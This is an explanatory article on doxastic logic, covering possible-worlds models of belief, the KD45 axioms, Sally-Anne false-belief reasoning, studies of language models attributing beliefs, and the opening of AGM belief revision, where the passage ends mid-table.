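# Doxastic logic: modelling an agent's beliefs as a set of possible worlds

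## What it means to model beliefs as possible worlds

Doxastic logic, from the Greek *doxa* (opinion), is the branch of logic that studies belief. Logicians treat "believes that" much as they treat "not" or "necessarily", as an expression with rules, and ask what follows from the claim that somebody believes something. If Ann believes that the bank and the shop are both shut, she surely believes that the bank is shut. It is less clear whether she also believes that she believes this, and philosophers have argued both sides. Epistemic logic, the related study of knowledge, uses nearly the same tools, and economists and computer scientists work with both.

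Most of the field relies on a single picture of belief, which goes back to the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In this picture, a believer has ruled out some of the ways things could be, and she believes whatever holds in all the ways that remain.

### One agent and two facts

Mira works in a windowless basement office. At the end of the workday, she cares about two yes-or-no questions: is it raining, and is her train late? There are four possible combinations of answers. Logicians call each combination a possible world, meaning a complete way things could be. "Complete" here means only that the combination settles every question the model can express.

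Mira hears a drumming noise overhead and takes it for rain. She has heard nothing about the train.

| World | Raining? | Train late? | Has Mira ruled it out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w1 | yes | yes | no |
| w2 | yes | no | no |
| w3 | no | yes | yes |
| w4 | no | no | yes |

The worlds w1 and w2 are her belief worlds, the ones she has not ruled out given everything she believes. Many authors call them doxastic alternatives. We can read her opinions off the table. "It is raining" is true in both belief worlds, so she believes it. "It is dry" is false in both, so she disbelieves it; that is, she believes its negation. "The train is late" is true in w1 and false in w2, so she leaves it open. She believes neither that the train is late nor that it is on time. The logic depends on the distinction between not believing a claim and believing its negation, which everyday English blurs, since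 "I don't believe it's late" usually means "I believe it's not".

We can count Mira's beliefs if we treat sentences that are true in the same worlds as the same claim. The model then has sixteen claims, one for each subset of its four worlds. Mira believes four of them: that it is raining, that it is raining or the train is late, that it is raining or the train is on time, and the trivial claim that is true in every world. She disbelieves their negations and leaves the other eight open. If a colleague convinced her that the train was on time, she would also rule out w1. She would then have one belief world, believe eight claims, disbelieve eight and leave none open. So fewer belief worlds mean more beliefs and less uncertainty. An agent with no belief worlds would believe all sixteen claims, including contradictions.

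The model covers only its two questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) points out that the standard approach fixes the list of basic facts at the start, which leaves out agents who come to think of a new question or are temporarily unaware of an old one. To represent Mira starting to wonder about the platform number, the modeller would have to build a larger set of worlds.

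### The Kripke model

The table treats Mira's beliefs as fixed. But what somebody believes is itself a fact that could have been otherwise, and people have beliefs about such facts. A general model therefore has to give the agent's belief worlds at each world separately. The standard structure for this is the Kripke model, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke. It has three parts:

- W, a non-empty set of possible worlds.
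- R, the accessibility relation. "wRv" means that v is one of the agent's belief worlds at w. Diagrams show it as an arrow from w to v.
- V, the valuation, which assigns to each basic sentence the set of worlds where it is true.

"Not", "and" and "or" work in the ordinary way, one world at a time. The new item is the belief operator B, where Bp means that the agent believes p:

**Bp is true at w if and only if p is true at every world v such that wRv.**

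The same clause covers beliefs about beliefs, because p can itself contain a B. In Mira's case, suppose that arrows run from each of the four worlds to w1 and w2, and that the actual world is w3, where the noise comes from a water pump, the street is dry, and the train is late. "Mira believes that it is raining" is true at w3 because it is raining at w1 and w2. She also believes that she believes it, because the arrows from w1 and w2 lead to w1 and w2 again, so "Mira believes that it is raining" is true at both of those worlds.

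According to *Where's the Bridge?* (Hendricks and Symons 2006), logicians including Rudolf Carnap, Arthur Prior and G.H. von Wright had seen before 1962 that talk of knowledge and belief follows patterns that can be written as axioms. They lacked a suitable account of what the formulas meant, which Hintikka supplied. On his account, an agent believes p when p holds in every possibility compatible with what she believes. Attributing a belief to someone thus divides the possibilities into those that fit the belief and those that do not.

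The possibilities in Hintikka's 1962 book are "model sets", sets of sentences that could be true together. *Mainstream and Formal Epistemology*, a review of a later textbook in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, stresses that model sets are not complete descriptions of worlds. A model set might contain "It is raining" and nothing about trains, whereas w1 and w2 each have to cover the train too. Later authors recast the idea in Kripke's terms. Hintikka described his view as the possible-worlds analysis in a 1989 abstract, but Hendricks and Symons quote him in 2003 preferring the word "scenarios" and calling talk of possible worlds "a symptom of intellectual megalomania". "Scenarios" does suit Mira's example better, since each of her "worlds" is a two-line description of a commute.

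### The axioms of KD45

A logic of belief can also start from axioms instead of an accessibility relation. The usual list adds four axioms to ordinary propositional logic, and each except K corresponds to a condition on that relation.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | If the agent believes that p implies q, and believes p, then she believes q. | none |
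| D | Bp → ¬B¬p | If she believes p, she does not also believe not-p. | Serial: every world has at least one arrow leading out of it. |
| 4 | Bp → BBp | If she believes p, she believes that she believes p. | Transitive: if wRv and vRu, then wRu. |
| 5 | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | If she does not believe p, she believes that she does not believe p. | Euclidean: if wRv and wRu, then vRu. |

Under another rule, necessitation, if p is a theorem of the logic, then so is Bp. This means that the agent believes every logical truth. The rule applies only to sentences provable without premises, so it does not imply that she believes everything that is true, such as every fact about the weather.

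Together, K and necessitation imply that an agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs, a property called closure. Axiom D requires the agent's beliefs to be consistent. Axioms 4 and 5 are usually called positive and negative introspection. The resulting system, KD45, is the standard logic of idealised belief.

The link between transitivity and positive introspection takes three lines:

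1. Suppose Bp is true at w. Let v be any belief world at w, and let u be any belief world at v.
2. By transitivity u is also a belief world at w, so p is true at u.
3. Since u could have been any belief world at v, Bp is true at v. Since v could have been any belief world at w, BBp is true at w.

The link holds in the other direction too. Suppose the relation is not transitive, so there are worlds w, v and u where wRv and vRu hold but wRu fails. Make p false at u and true everywhere else. Then the agent believes p at w but not at v. Since v is one of her belief worlds at w, she does not believe at w that she believes p.

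Mira's model can be damaged in the same way by redrawing the arrows from w2 so that they lead to w2 and w4, and leaving the rest unchanged. At w3 she still believes that it is raining, because her belief worlds there are still w1 and w2. But at w2 she no longer believes it, because her belief worlds there now include w4, where it is dry. So at w3 she believes that it is raining without believing that she believes it. The missing arrow is the one from w3 to w4.

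Negative introspection can fail too. If we restore the original arrows and delete the one from w1 to w2, Mira still has no view on the train at w3. But at w1, which she has not ruled out, she believes that the train is late, because w1 is now her only belief world there. So at w3 she does not believe that the train is late, and she does not believe that she lacks this belief. The relation is still transitive, so she still has positive introspection.

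D requires every world to have at least one arrow out. If a world has none, there are no belief worlds to check, so "p is true at every belief world" holds vacuously for every p, including contradictions, as in the earlier sixteen-beliefs case.

K and necessitation hold in every Kripke model, so they place no condition on R. Anyone who uses these models has already accepted closure, but consistency and introspection are optional. A formula is provable in KD45 if and only if it is true at every world of every model whose relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean. Caie's *Doxastic Logic* sets out this result and the corresponding ones for weaker logics, such as KD4, which omits 5. A dispute about introspection can therefore focus on either the principles or the conditions on R.

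### Why belief can be false and knowledge cannot

The list omits the familiar axiom T, Bp → p, which would make everything the agent believes true, a much stronger demand than consistency. The matching condition on R is reflexivity, an arrow from every world to itself. Mira's model lacks such an arrow at w3, the actual world, so she has ruled out the world she is in. People often do this, so a logic of belief has to allow it. Caie notes that even an idealised believer may be wrong about how things are.

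Mira cannot detect the problem by reflection, though. When v and u are the same world, the Euclidean condition implies that if wRv, then vRv. Every belief world therefore has an arrow to itself, even when the actual world does not, so Bp → p holds throughout her belief worlds. For each thing she believes, a KD45 believer thus also believes that if she believes it, it is true.

For knowledge, T is the one principle that nearly everybody accepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference from belief with Zoe, who cannot see her yard but can always hear the hen and never the dog. The yard has a hen and no dog. Zoe cannot tell this world apart from the one with both animals, so she knows there is a hen but not whether there is a dog. Her model has the same four-world layout as Mira's, but its arrows join worlds that Zoe cannot tell apart. Since nobody can tell a world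 apart from itself, every world, including the actual one, has an arrow to itself. This makes R an equivalence relation (reflexive, symmetric and transitive) and the logic S5, which also results from adding T to KD45.

To study knowledge and belief together, logicians give the model two relations between worlds, one for each, drawn as arrows. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (van Ditmarsch, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) connects them with three principles. An agent believes whatever she knows. If she believes something, she knows that she believes it, and if she does not believe it, she knows that she does not. The paper proves that under these principles, with S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, the belief arrows determine the knowledge arrows. Two worlds are indistinguishable to the agent exactly when a chain of belief arrows joins them, where each arrow can be followed in either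 direction.

In Mira's case, chains of arrows join all four worlds, so she knows nothing about the weather, even at w1, where her belief in rain is true, because she would have held the same belief at w3. This seems fair, since she cannot tell a pump from a rainstorm. But S5 also includes negative introspection for knowledge (axiom 5), so Mira knows that she does not know whether it is raining. Since she believes what she knows, she is fully convinced both that it is raining and that she does not know it. Few people who make an honest mistake are in that state, because they normally think that they know. Axiom 5 for knowledge is the obvious source of the problem, and logicians have proposed several weaker systems without it, including S4. Axiom 5 for belief does not face this particular objection, because a belief does not have to be true.

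### Three readings of the model

Nobody believes every logical truth. Whether that counts against KD45 depends on what the model is for, and Caie distinguishes three answers.

On the descriptive reading, the model describes general features of actual agents' beliefs, so whether its axioms are true of people is a substantive question. Caie cites Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who argue that the nature of belief itself makes a possible-worlds model appropriate. Caie also cites Sydney Shoemaker, who holds that positive introspection is, at least in certain cases, part of believing, and Timothy Williamson, whose arguments seriously challenge both introspection principles.

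On the idealised reading, the model describes a believer who is perfect in certain ways. Caie thinks it is a mistake to ask whether KD45 is the true logic of ideal belief, because there are many possible idealisations, some with negative introspection and some without. A modeller picks one because it is useful for a particular purpose.

On the normative reading, the axioms are requirements of rationality, and someone who violates them is to that extent irrational. Caie compares this reading to the view of Bayesians, who represent an agent's degrees of belief as probabilities and hold that a rational agent's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. It again matters which axioms are correct, because one might hold that people ought to be consistent and accept what follows from their beliefs, but deny that anyone is irrational for failing to notice what she believes.

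The idealised and normative readings differ, because we are not always obliged to believe what an ideal agent would. In Caie's counterexample, an idealised agent would plausibly believe that she is idealised, but an ordinary rational person has no obligation to believe this about herself, and should not. Caie calls the example somewhat facile, but KD45 contains a version of it. Axiom D is a theorem, so by necessitation the agent believes, for every p, that she does not believe both p and not-p. These beliefs are correct for the ideal agent, but a real person who has caught herself in contradictions before has good evidence that they would not all be true of her.

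An objection to K therefore has to specify whether it is directed at K as a description, a norm or an idealisation. Suppose an experimenter finds that people who accept p, and accept that p implies q, often fail to accept q. This counts against K as a description of people. It doesn't count against K as a norm, since people break norms that apply to them, or as an idealisation, since the modeller never claimed that people were like that. Williamson's doubts about introspection in actual agents likewise count against introspection principles only as descriptions. Extending an objection from the description to the norm requires a further premise, for instance that nobody can be required to do what no finite mind could do. That premise is plausible, but it is a claim about obligation, and no experiment on reasoning will establish it.

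Caie observes that someone might also mix the readings, taking only closure and logical truth as norms but still studying consistent, introspective believers as a useful idealisation.

### Sets of worlds and sets of sentences

An older and more obvious way to record what someone believes is to list sentences. Logicians call the set of all sentences an agent believes her belief set. The two representations are closely related. The sentences true in both of Mira's belief worlds, w1 and w2, form a belief set, and w1 and w2 are the worlds where all of those sentences are true.

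Representing beliefs as a set of worlds erases the difference between sentences that are true in the same worlds. "It is raining" and "Either it is raining and the train is late, or it is raining and the train is not late" are both true at w1 and w2 only. They are therefore the same claim in the model, and Mira cannot believe one without the other. A list of sentences can include the short one and omit the long one, which may well be accurate for a real person who has never considered the long one. The same failure to distinguish sentences underlies logical omniscience, the property of believing every logical truth and every consequence of one's beliefs, which Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, acknowledged as a seemingly grave objection to his approach.

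A list of sentences can draw finer distinctions than a set of worlds only if it can leave out some of the logical consequences of its sentences. The theory of belief change that grew out of work by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson in 1985 uses sets of sentences, but Caie points out that its standard version assumes these sets are logically closed. A closed set that contains the short sentence about rain also contains the long one, so it draws no finer distinctions than a set of worlds does. An unclosed list can contain one without the other, but it can also contain "The bank and the shop are shut" without "The bank is shut", unless the theorist adds a rule against it. Unlike a set of worlds, a list also has to be in some language, which makes it awkward to say what a Finnish speaker and an English speaker both believe, or what a dog believes when it expects its dinner.

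### What a world is made of

In a Kripke model, a world is a point with no inner structure. The valuation specifies which facts hold there, and arrows connect it to other points. Two papers from December 2025 replace these points with structures built from the agents themselves. Both adapt a geometric approach from distributed computing, where several machines each have only partial information about the system.

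Van Ditmarsch and his coauthors start from local states, each of which is one agent's perspective on the situation. A world is a collection of compatible local states, one for each agent. Mathematically, it is a directed hyperedge, a generalised arrow that can join many points, some at its tail and the others at its head. An agent in a world considers that world possible if her local state is in the tail, and has ruled it out if her local state is in the head. At w3, Mira's local state would therefore be in the head.

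Bjorndahl and Sink (2025), in *A Semantics for Belief in Simplicial Complexes*, represent worlds as solid shapes instead. With three agents, each world is a filled triangle, and each corner is one agent's perspective. If two triangles share Mira's corner, she cannot tell those worlds apart. This works well for knowledge, but a triangle always shares its corners with itself, so agents can never rule out the actual world, which makes false belief impossible. Bjorndahl and Sink therefore give each agent her own smaller collection of triangles, and only these count in determining what she believes. They prove that if all the agents shared a single collection, each would be certain that the others' beliefs were true.

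Both papers recover the KD45 axioms for belief, though van Ditmarsch and colleagues add one, that agents are never wrong about their own local facts. Giving the worlds structure makes models larger. One of Bjorndahl and Sink's examples has three agents and three worlds when drawn with arrows, but they have to expand it to nine worlds before they can turn it into triangles. They suspect that few readers will find the triangles easier to understand.

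## A moved marble: how two agents come to have different beliefs

Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Then Sally comes back. Psychologists tell or show this story to young children and ask where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble. Bolander notes in *Seeing is Believing* that children under four generally fail. They answer "in the box", where the marble really is.

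Tests of this kind go back to work by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner in 1983. Psychologists use them to measure theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to other people. The tester often also asks where the marble really is, because a child who had lost track of the move and thought the marble was still in the basket would get the question about Sally right by accident.

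### Two worlds and two believers

Mira's model had one believer. To model several, logicians keep a single set of worlds and give each agent her own accessibility relation, and so her own belief operator. Bₐ means "Anne believes that" and Bₛ means "Sally believes that". Two worlds are enough for the story: b, where the marble is in the basket, and x, where it is in the box. After Anne moves the marble, x is the actual world.

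| At world | Sally's belief worlds | Anne's belief worlds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b (basket) | b | b |
| x (box, actual) | b | x |

Whichever world is actual, Sally's only belief world is b and Anne's is the actual world. Both relations are serial, transitive and Euclidean, so both girls are ideal KD45 believers, and Sally's false belief about the marble doesn't come from a flaw in her reasoning.

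The model also settles what each believes about the other. To evaluate a nested belief, we follow one arrow for each "believes", starting with the outermost believer, and look at where the marble is when we stop. All of the following are true at x:

| Sentence | Path |
| --- | --- |
| Anne believes that the marble is in the box. | x → x |
| Sally believes that it is in the basket. | x → b |
| Anne believes that Sally believes that it is in the basket. | x → x → b |
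| Sally believes that Anne believes that it is in the basket. | x → b → b |
| Anne believes that Sally believes that Anne believes that it is in the basket. | x → x → b → b |

So Anne is right about where the marble is and what Sally believes. Sally is wrong about where the marble is, and also about what Anne believes, since she thinks Anne shares her belief. A path that enters world b never leaves it, so Sally thinks that she and Anne agree about the marble, that they both believe they agree, and so on.

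The child who takes the test is a third agent. To pass, she has to believe that the marble is not in the basket and also believe that Sally believes it is. Bolander identifies two principles that would make this impossible. The first is that if a believes that b believes p, then a believes p too. The corresponding principle for knowledge, which Hintikka called transmissibility, holds because whatever somebody knows is true. The principle fails for belief, as Anne's case shows. The second is the converse, that if a believes p, then a believes that b believes p. A child who followed this principle would believe that Sally believes the marble is not in the basket. She could not consistently also believe that Sally believes it is, because a KD45 agent cannot attribute contradictory beliefs to another. To stay consistent, she would have to answer "in the box", as a three-year-old does.

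### How unequal observation produces the model

The two-world model describes the situation after the move, but not how the girls came to have different beliefs. Both were watching when Sally put the marble in the basket, so they started with the same belief about where it was. One world is enough to represent that earlier situation. The marble is in the basket in that world, and each girl has an arrow from the world to itself.

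Dynamic epistemic logic studies how actions and messages change what agents know and believe. Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Slawomir Solecki introduced its main tool, the event model, in 1998. An event model looks like a Kripke model, but its points represent possible events instead of possible worlds. An agent's arrow leads from what is really happening to what she thinks is happening. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to occur. Later authors added postconditions, which specify the facts that the event changes.

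Anne's move takes two events:

| Event | Precondition | Effect | Sally thinks it is | Anne thinks it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| move (actual) | none | marble goes from basket to box | nothing | move |
| nothing | none | no change | nothing | nothing |

A calculation called product update then combines the old Kripke model with the event model:

1. Pair every old world with every event whose precondition is true there. There is one old world, which we can call s, and neither event has a precondition, so we get two pairs: (s, move) and (s, nothing).
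2. Apply the effects. In (s, move) the marble is now in the box. In (s, nothing) it is still in the basket. These are the worlds x and b.
3. Draw an agent's arrow from one pair to another if she had an arrow between the two old worlds and also has one between the two events. Both girls had an arrow from s to s, so only the events matter. Sally's arrow from "move" to "nothing" becomes an arrow from x to b. Anne's arrow from "move" to itself becomes an arrow from x to x. Both girls' arrows from "nothing" to itself become arrows from b to b.
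4. The actual world is the pair made of the old actual world and the actual event, which is x.

The result is the table above. In this construction, world b represents the present rather than the past. It is how things would be now if Anne had left the marble alone, as Sally thinks she did.

The girls begin with identical beliefs and follow the same rule for updating them, so the whole difference between them comes from one arrow in the event model, the one that records what Sally failed to see. (Whether two rational agents can still disagree after they compare notes is a harder matter, for a later section.)

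Suppose Sally puts the marble in the basket, stays, and watches Anne move it. Bolander points out that if we model Anne's action with the same two events, product update still gives Sally the false belief that the marble is in the basket. This happens because we built "Sally thinks nothing is happening" into the event model, although the story describes only Anne moving the marble. Whoever builds the event model therefore has to work out what Sally notices, which is the hard part of the test, before applying the update.

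He fixes this by attaching conditions to the arrows. Sally's arrow from "move" leads to "move" if she can see Anne, and to "nothing" if she can't. Leaving the room becomes a separate action that changes who can see whom. A single template with two events then covers any action by any agent, however many people are around. Standard event models can express the same thing, but they need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events for n agents, or 513 for ten. *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes a reasoning system of this type on a humanoid robot.

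The story stops before Sally looks for her marble, so she never has to correct her false belief. Product update as defined here cannot model that correction. Suppose that Anne truthfully announces that the marble is in the box. A truthful announcement is usually modelled as an event that everybody hears, with "the marble is in the box" as its precondition. World b fails the precondition and is removed. But b was Sally's only belief world at x, so she now has none and therefore believes everything, whereas a real Sally would change her mind. Bolander avoids this problem by using only stories without announcements. His actions have no preconditions, so they never remove an agent's last belief world.

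### What the two girls believe together

There are at least two ways to define what a group believes. Common belief, the demanding one, requires that everyone believes p, everyone believes that everyone believes p, and so on without end. In Caie's rule for Kripke models, p is common belief at a world w when p is true at every world reachable from w by a chain of one or more arrows, where each arrow may belong to any agent.

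At b, every arrow leads back to b, so it is common belief there that the marble is in the basket. At x, Anne's arrow leads back to x and Sally's leads to b, so we can reach both worlds. Common belief at x therefore includes only what is true in both, for example that the marble is in the basket or the box.

The sentence "it is common belief that the marble is in the basket" is false at x. For the group to have negative introspection, it would have to be common belief at x that this sentence is false. But the sentence is true at b, which is reachable from x. So negative introspection fails for common belief at x, even though Anne and Sally each have it. In the story, the girls do not share a belief about the basket, but Sally thinks they do, so their lack of a common belief is not itself commonly believed.

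Common belief always has positive introspection, even in groups whose members lack it, because a chain of arrows followed by another chain is still a chain. If each agent's beliefs are consistent, so are the group's common beliefs.

The logic of common belief among KD45 agents is still stronger than KD4, the system without axiom 5. It has a further principle: it is always common belief that whatever is common belief is true. Suppose that a third child moves the marble while Sally and Anne are both out. Both girls' arrows now lead from x to b, and they share a false common belief that the marble is in the basket. But b is the only world they can reach, and it has an arrow to itself, so their common beliefs are all true there. The logician Andreas Herzig, who reportedly considered finding this logic the most important open problem in epistemic logic, conjectured that adding the principle to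 KD4 would complete it.

Ågotnes (2025), in *Common Belief Revisited*, proves that it does not. One more axiom is needed, and it depends on how many agents there are. To state the version for two agents, call a claim *live* if the group has no common belief that it is false. The axiom says that if three claims are live, then it is also live that at least two of those three are live. The proof that it holds is short:

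1. If three claims are live at w, there are chains of arrows from w to three worlds, one where each claim is true.
2. There are only two agents, so at least two of these chains begin with an arrow of the same agent. Say that they are Anne's, and that they lead to v and u.
3. Anne's relation is Euclidean, so she also has an arrow from v to u. From v we can therefore continue along the first chain, or cross to u and continue along the second. Two of the claims are live at v, and v is reachable from w.

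With three agents, each chain can begin with a different person, and the argument fails. Suppose the marble is under the bed, but Sally is certain that it is in the basket, Anne that it is in the box, and their friend Tom that it is in a drawer, and each assumes that the other two agree. All three of these locations are live at the actual world, but only one is live at each of the worlds the children have in mind. A list of what is and is not common belief in a group can therefore be enough to show that the group has more than two members, even if the list mentions none of them. Ågotnes shows that KD4, Herzig's principle and the axiom for the right number of agents together give a complete logic of common belief, for a language that can express the common beliefs of the whole group but not the beliefs of individuals.

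The other notion, distributed belief, is what follows from everyone's beliefs combined. We keep only the worlds that are belief worlds for every agent and check what is true in them. This often works well. Mira believes that it is raining and has no view on the train. Suppose a colleague has no view on either question but believes the train is late whenever it rains. The only world that neither has ruled out is w1, where it is raining and the train is late. So they have a distributed belief that the train is late, although neither of them believes it individually.

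Pooling works badly for Sally and Anne. At x, Sally's only belief world is b and Anne's is x, so no world is compatible with both their beliefs. The pair therefore have a distributed belief in everything, including that the marble is in the basket and that it is not. Caie notes that, in general, distributed belief inherits both kinds of introspection from the individuals but not their consistency. Distributed knowledge is always consistent, because the actual world is compatible with everything each agent knows. Pooling beliefs only makes sense for people who don't already contradict each other, and when they do, someone has to decide whose opinion to drop.

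### Testing language models on other people's beliefs

Researchers now give similar tests to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The tests measure whether a model can correctly report somebody else's belief. Whether the model has beliefs of its own is a separate question, discussed in a later section.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, built KaBLE, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with 13,000 questions across 13 tasks, some on facts and some on who believes or knows them. The most revealing task presents the statement "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The possible answers are yes, no and undeterminable. X is true in half of the questions and false in the other half, but the correct answer is always yes. In logical terms, the question is whether Bp follows from Bp.

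Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release on the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, gives averages for 24 models, including GPT-4o and models from DeepSeek. Models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) were 38.6% less likely to acknowledge a false first-person belief than a true one, and GPT-4o and later models were 34.3% less likely. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering. When the believer was a third person ("Mary believes that..."), the drop in accuracy was 15.5% for the older models and 1.6% for the newer ones.

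By 2025, the newer models rarely made mistakes about what Mary believed but often made them about what the user believed. They may have taken the first-person question as a request to check the claim, since people who have just stated a belief don't normally ask whether they hold it. This explanation seems more natural than an inability to separate belief from fact, which should have caused mistakes about Mary too.

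Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, tested this explanation. They reworded each of the 1,000 first-person questions from KaBLE with 18 expressions of belief and doubt, then put the questions to ten open-weight models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. With "I believe", the models were on average 28 percentage points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. The average gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", the models were on average 14 points more accurate on false claims.

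Nguyen and Salim also had another language model sort a sample of the written reasoning. The tested model had fact-checked the claim in about 43% of cases. When the claim was false, it answered correctly in 25% of these cases, against 76% of the rest. They followed up this correlation with an experiment, adding a sentence to remind the model that its job was "not fact checking" but answering the question about the user's belief. For four ordinary expressions of belief, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. An instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%.

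Averages conceal how much the models differ. These are some of the results for "I believe":

| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, told not to fact-check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

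The Qwen models date from 2026 and the Llama models from 2024, so newer models are not reliably better here. Judging by the last two rows, bigger models aren't either, although the 35B model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each word. The smallest Llama does badly even on true claims, so it may have a more basic problem.

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models have the capability but confuse one task with another. I think the claim that they have the capability needs a caveat, because a program that always answered yes would get full marks. Nguyen and Salim did check that the models were not just choosing whichever option came first. But a model can confirm a belief that the user stated one sentence earlier just by repeating it, and in about a sixth of the sampled cases the reasoning contained only repetition. The instruction experiment is good evidence that the low scores do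 not show an inability to represent false beliefs, but the high scores do not show much ability to represent them either.

A Sally-Anne question is a better test of that, because nobody states what Sally believes and the model has to work it out from what she saw. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used three such benchmarks. Hi-ToM has stories about moved objects, with questions that nest up to four believers. Big-ToM has more natural stories with one believer. FanToM has conversations that people join late or leave early. The researchers compared ordinary step-by-step prompting, where the model reasons in writing before it answers, with their own procedure, RecToM.

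RecToM makes the language model do something close to a product update. The model first lists the story's events, and the procedure records the state of the world after each one. To construct Sally's perspective, it keeps the states she could observe and fills each gap with her previous state, updated for any event she did observe. For "Anne believes that Sally believes", it constructs Anne's perspective from the full story, then Sally's from Anne's. The answer is whatever holds in the last state of the last perspective.

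| Model | Hi-ToM: ordinary → RecToM | Big-ToM: ordinary → RecToM | FanToM: ordinary → RecToM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.8% → 100% | 99.0% → 99.5% | 88.0% → 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% → 98.5% | 98.8% → 99.0% | 83.0% → 91.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 90.5% → 100% | 96.3% → 98.5% | 81.5% → 89.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 76.0% → 99.5% | 93.3% → 99.0% | 68.8% → 86.1% |

With ordinary prompting, these models handle simple false-belief stories well but make more errors when beliefs are nested. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 89% of Hi-ToM's questions with one believer and 60% of those with two, though these figures are rough because there were only 80 questions at each level. RecToM removes nearly all of these errors, but with it GPT-5.4 used about 6,600 tokens (chunks of text) per Hi-ToM question instead of 600.

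Lei and colleagues prove that beliefs in RecToM satisfy KD45. They define an agent as believing p if p holds in the perspective constructed for her. Each perspective is consistent, which gives axiom D. Constructing Sally's perspective from her own perspective changes nothing, which gives both kinds of introspection. The procedure satisfies something stronger than KD45, because each perspective ends in a single state and anything missing from that state counts as false. Every agent therefore has exactly one belief world and an opinion on every question. This works for Sally, who is certain about her marble, but the procedure could not represent Mira, who had no view on her train.

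The proof also can't guarantee that the perspectives are accurate. Most of RecToM's remaining errors on FanToM came from misjudging who had heard what, such as treating someone who heard only the end of a conversation as if she had heard all of it. The rules for who observes what come from each benchmark's description, and Lei and colleagues expect these rules to need more work in less tidy settings. Bolander's first event model for the marble had the same weakness.

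None of these studies tested closed models more recent than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models. Newer systems probably also do well on Mary and on simple Sally-Anne stories, since scores were already close to the maximum. The first-person failure is harder to predict. It varied widely between models of similar age, and one sentence of instruction removed most of it, so it may depend more on how a developer trains a model to treat users' mistakes than on how capable the model is.

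## A black swan: how beliefs change when evidence contradicts them

Ingrid traps wild birds to put identifying rings on them. She believes that all European swans are white, that the bird in her trap is a swan, that it comes from Sweden, and that Sweden is part of Europe. These beliefs imply that the bird is white. Then she opens the trap and sees that the bird is black.

The example comes from Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, where the four beliefs are entries in a database. They can't all be true if the bird is black, but any three of them can. So Ingrid has to give up at least one, and logic alone does not determine which. If she gives up "All European swans are white", she still has to decide which of its consequences to keep. She could keep "All European swans except this one are white" or the weaker "All European swans except some Swedish ones are white", since both are compatible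 with what she has seen.

### Deleting the refuted worlds

To keep the model small, suppose that Ingrid never doubts that the bird is a swan or that Sweden is in Europe. That leaves three questions. Here are four of the possible worlds, from the most plausible to the least plausible in her opinion:

| World | Are all European swans white? | Is the bird from Sweden? | Is the bird black? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
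| s1 | yes | yes | no |
| s2 | yes | no | no |
| s3 | no | yes | yes |
| s4 | yes | no | yes |

Three other combinations are consistent, but if we put them at the bottom of the list, they don't affect what Ingrid comes to believe in the cases below. Before she opens the trap, her only belief world is s1.

The simplest way to model learning is to delete every world where the new information is false. This fails for Ingrid because it removes s1 and leaves her with no belief worlds. It failed for Sally in the same way when Anne told her where the marble was.

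The worlds s3 and s4 survive the deletion, but a Kripke model doesn't determine which of them Ingrid should adopt. The table supplies a plausibility order, a ranking of worlds (with ties allowed) that determines what she would believe after learning something. Her belief worlds are the most plausible worlds overall. When she learns p, her new belief worlds are the most plausible worlds where p is true. The most plausible world with a black bird is s3, so Ingrid concludes that not all European swans are white, and still believes that this one is from Sweden. Similarly, if Sally ranks the world with the marble in the box second, she will adopt it when she finds the basket empty.

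### Expansion, contraction and revision

Most work on belief change builds on the theory that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985, known by their initials as AGM. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had previously studied how legal codes change, and Gärdenfors had worked on conditional sentences. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a logically closed belief set, K, and describes three ways to change it:

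- **Expansion** (K + p) adds p and everything that then follows, and removes nothing.
- **Contraction** (K ÷ p) removes p, together with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows from the rest.
- **Revision** (K * p) adds p and removes whatever has to go for the result to be consistent.

Expansion has an exact definition: K + p contains all the logical consequences of K and p together. Contraction and revision have no such definition, because they involve a choice. AGM instead sets out postulates, conditions that every rational way of choosing must meet. These are the eight for revision:

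| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | K * p is logically closed | She believes everything that follows from her new beliefs. |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | She believes the new information. |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | She adds nothing that doesn't follow from her old beliefs and the new information. |
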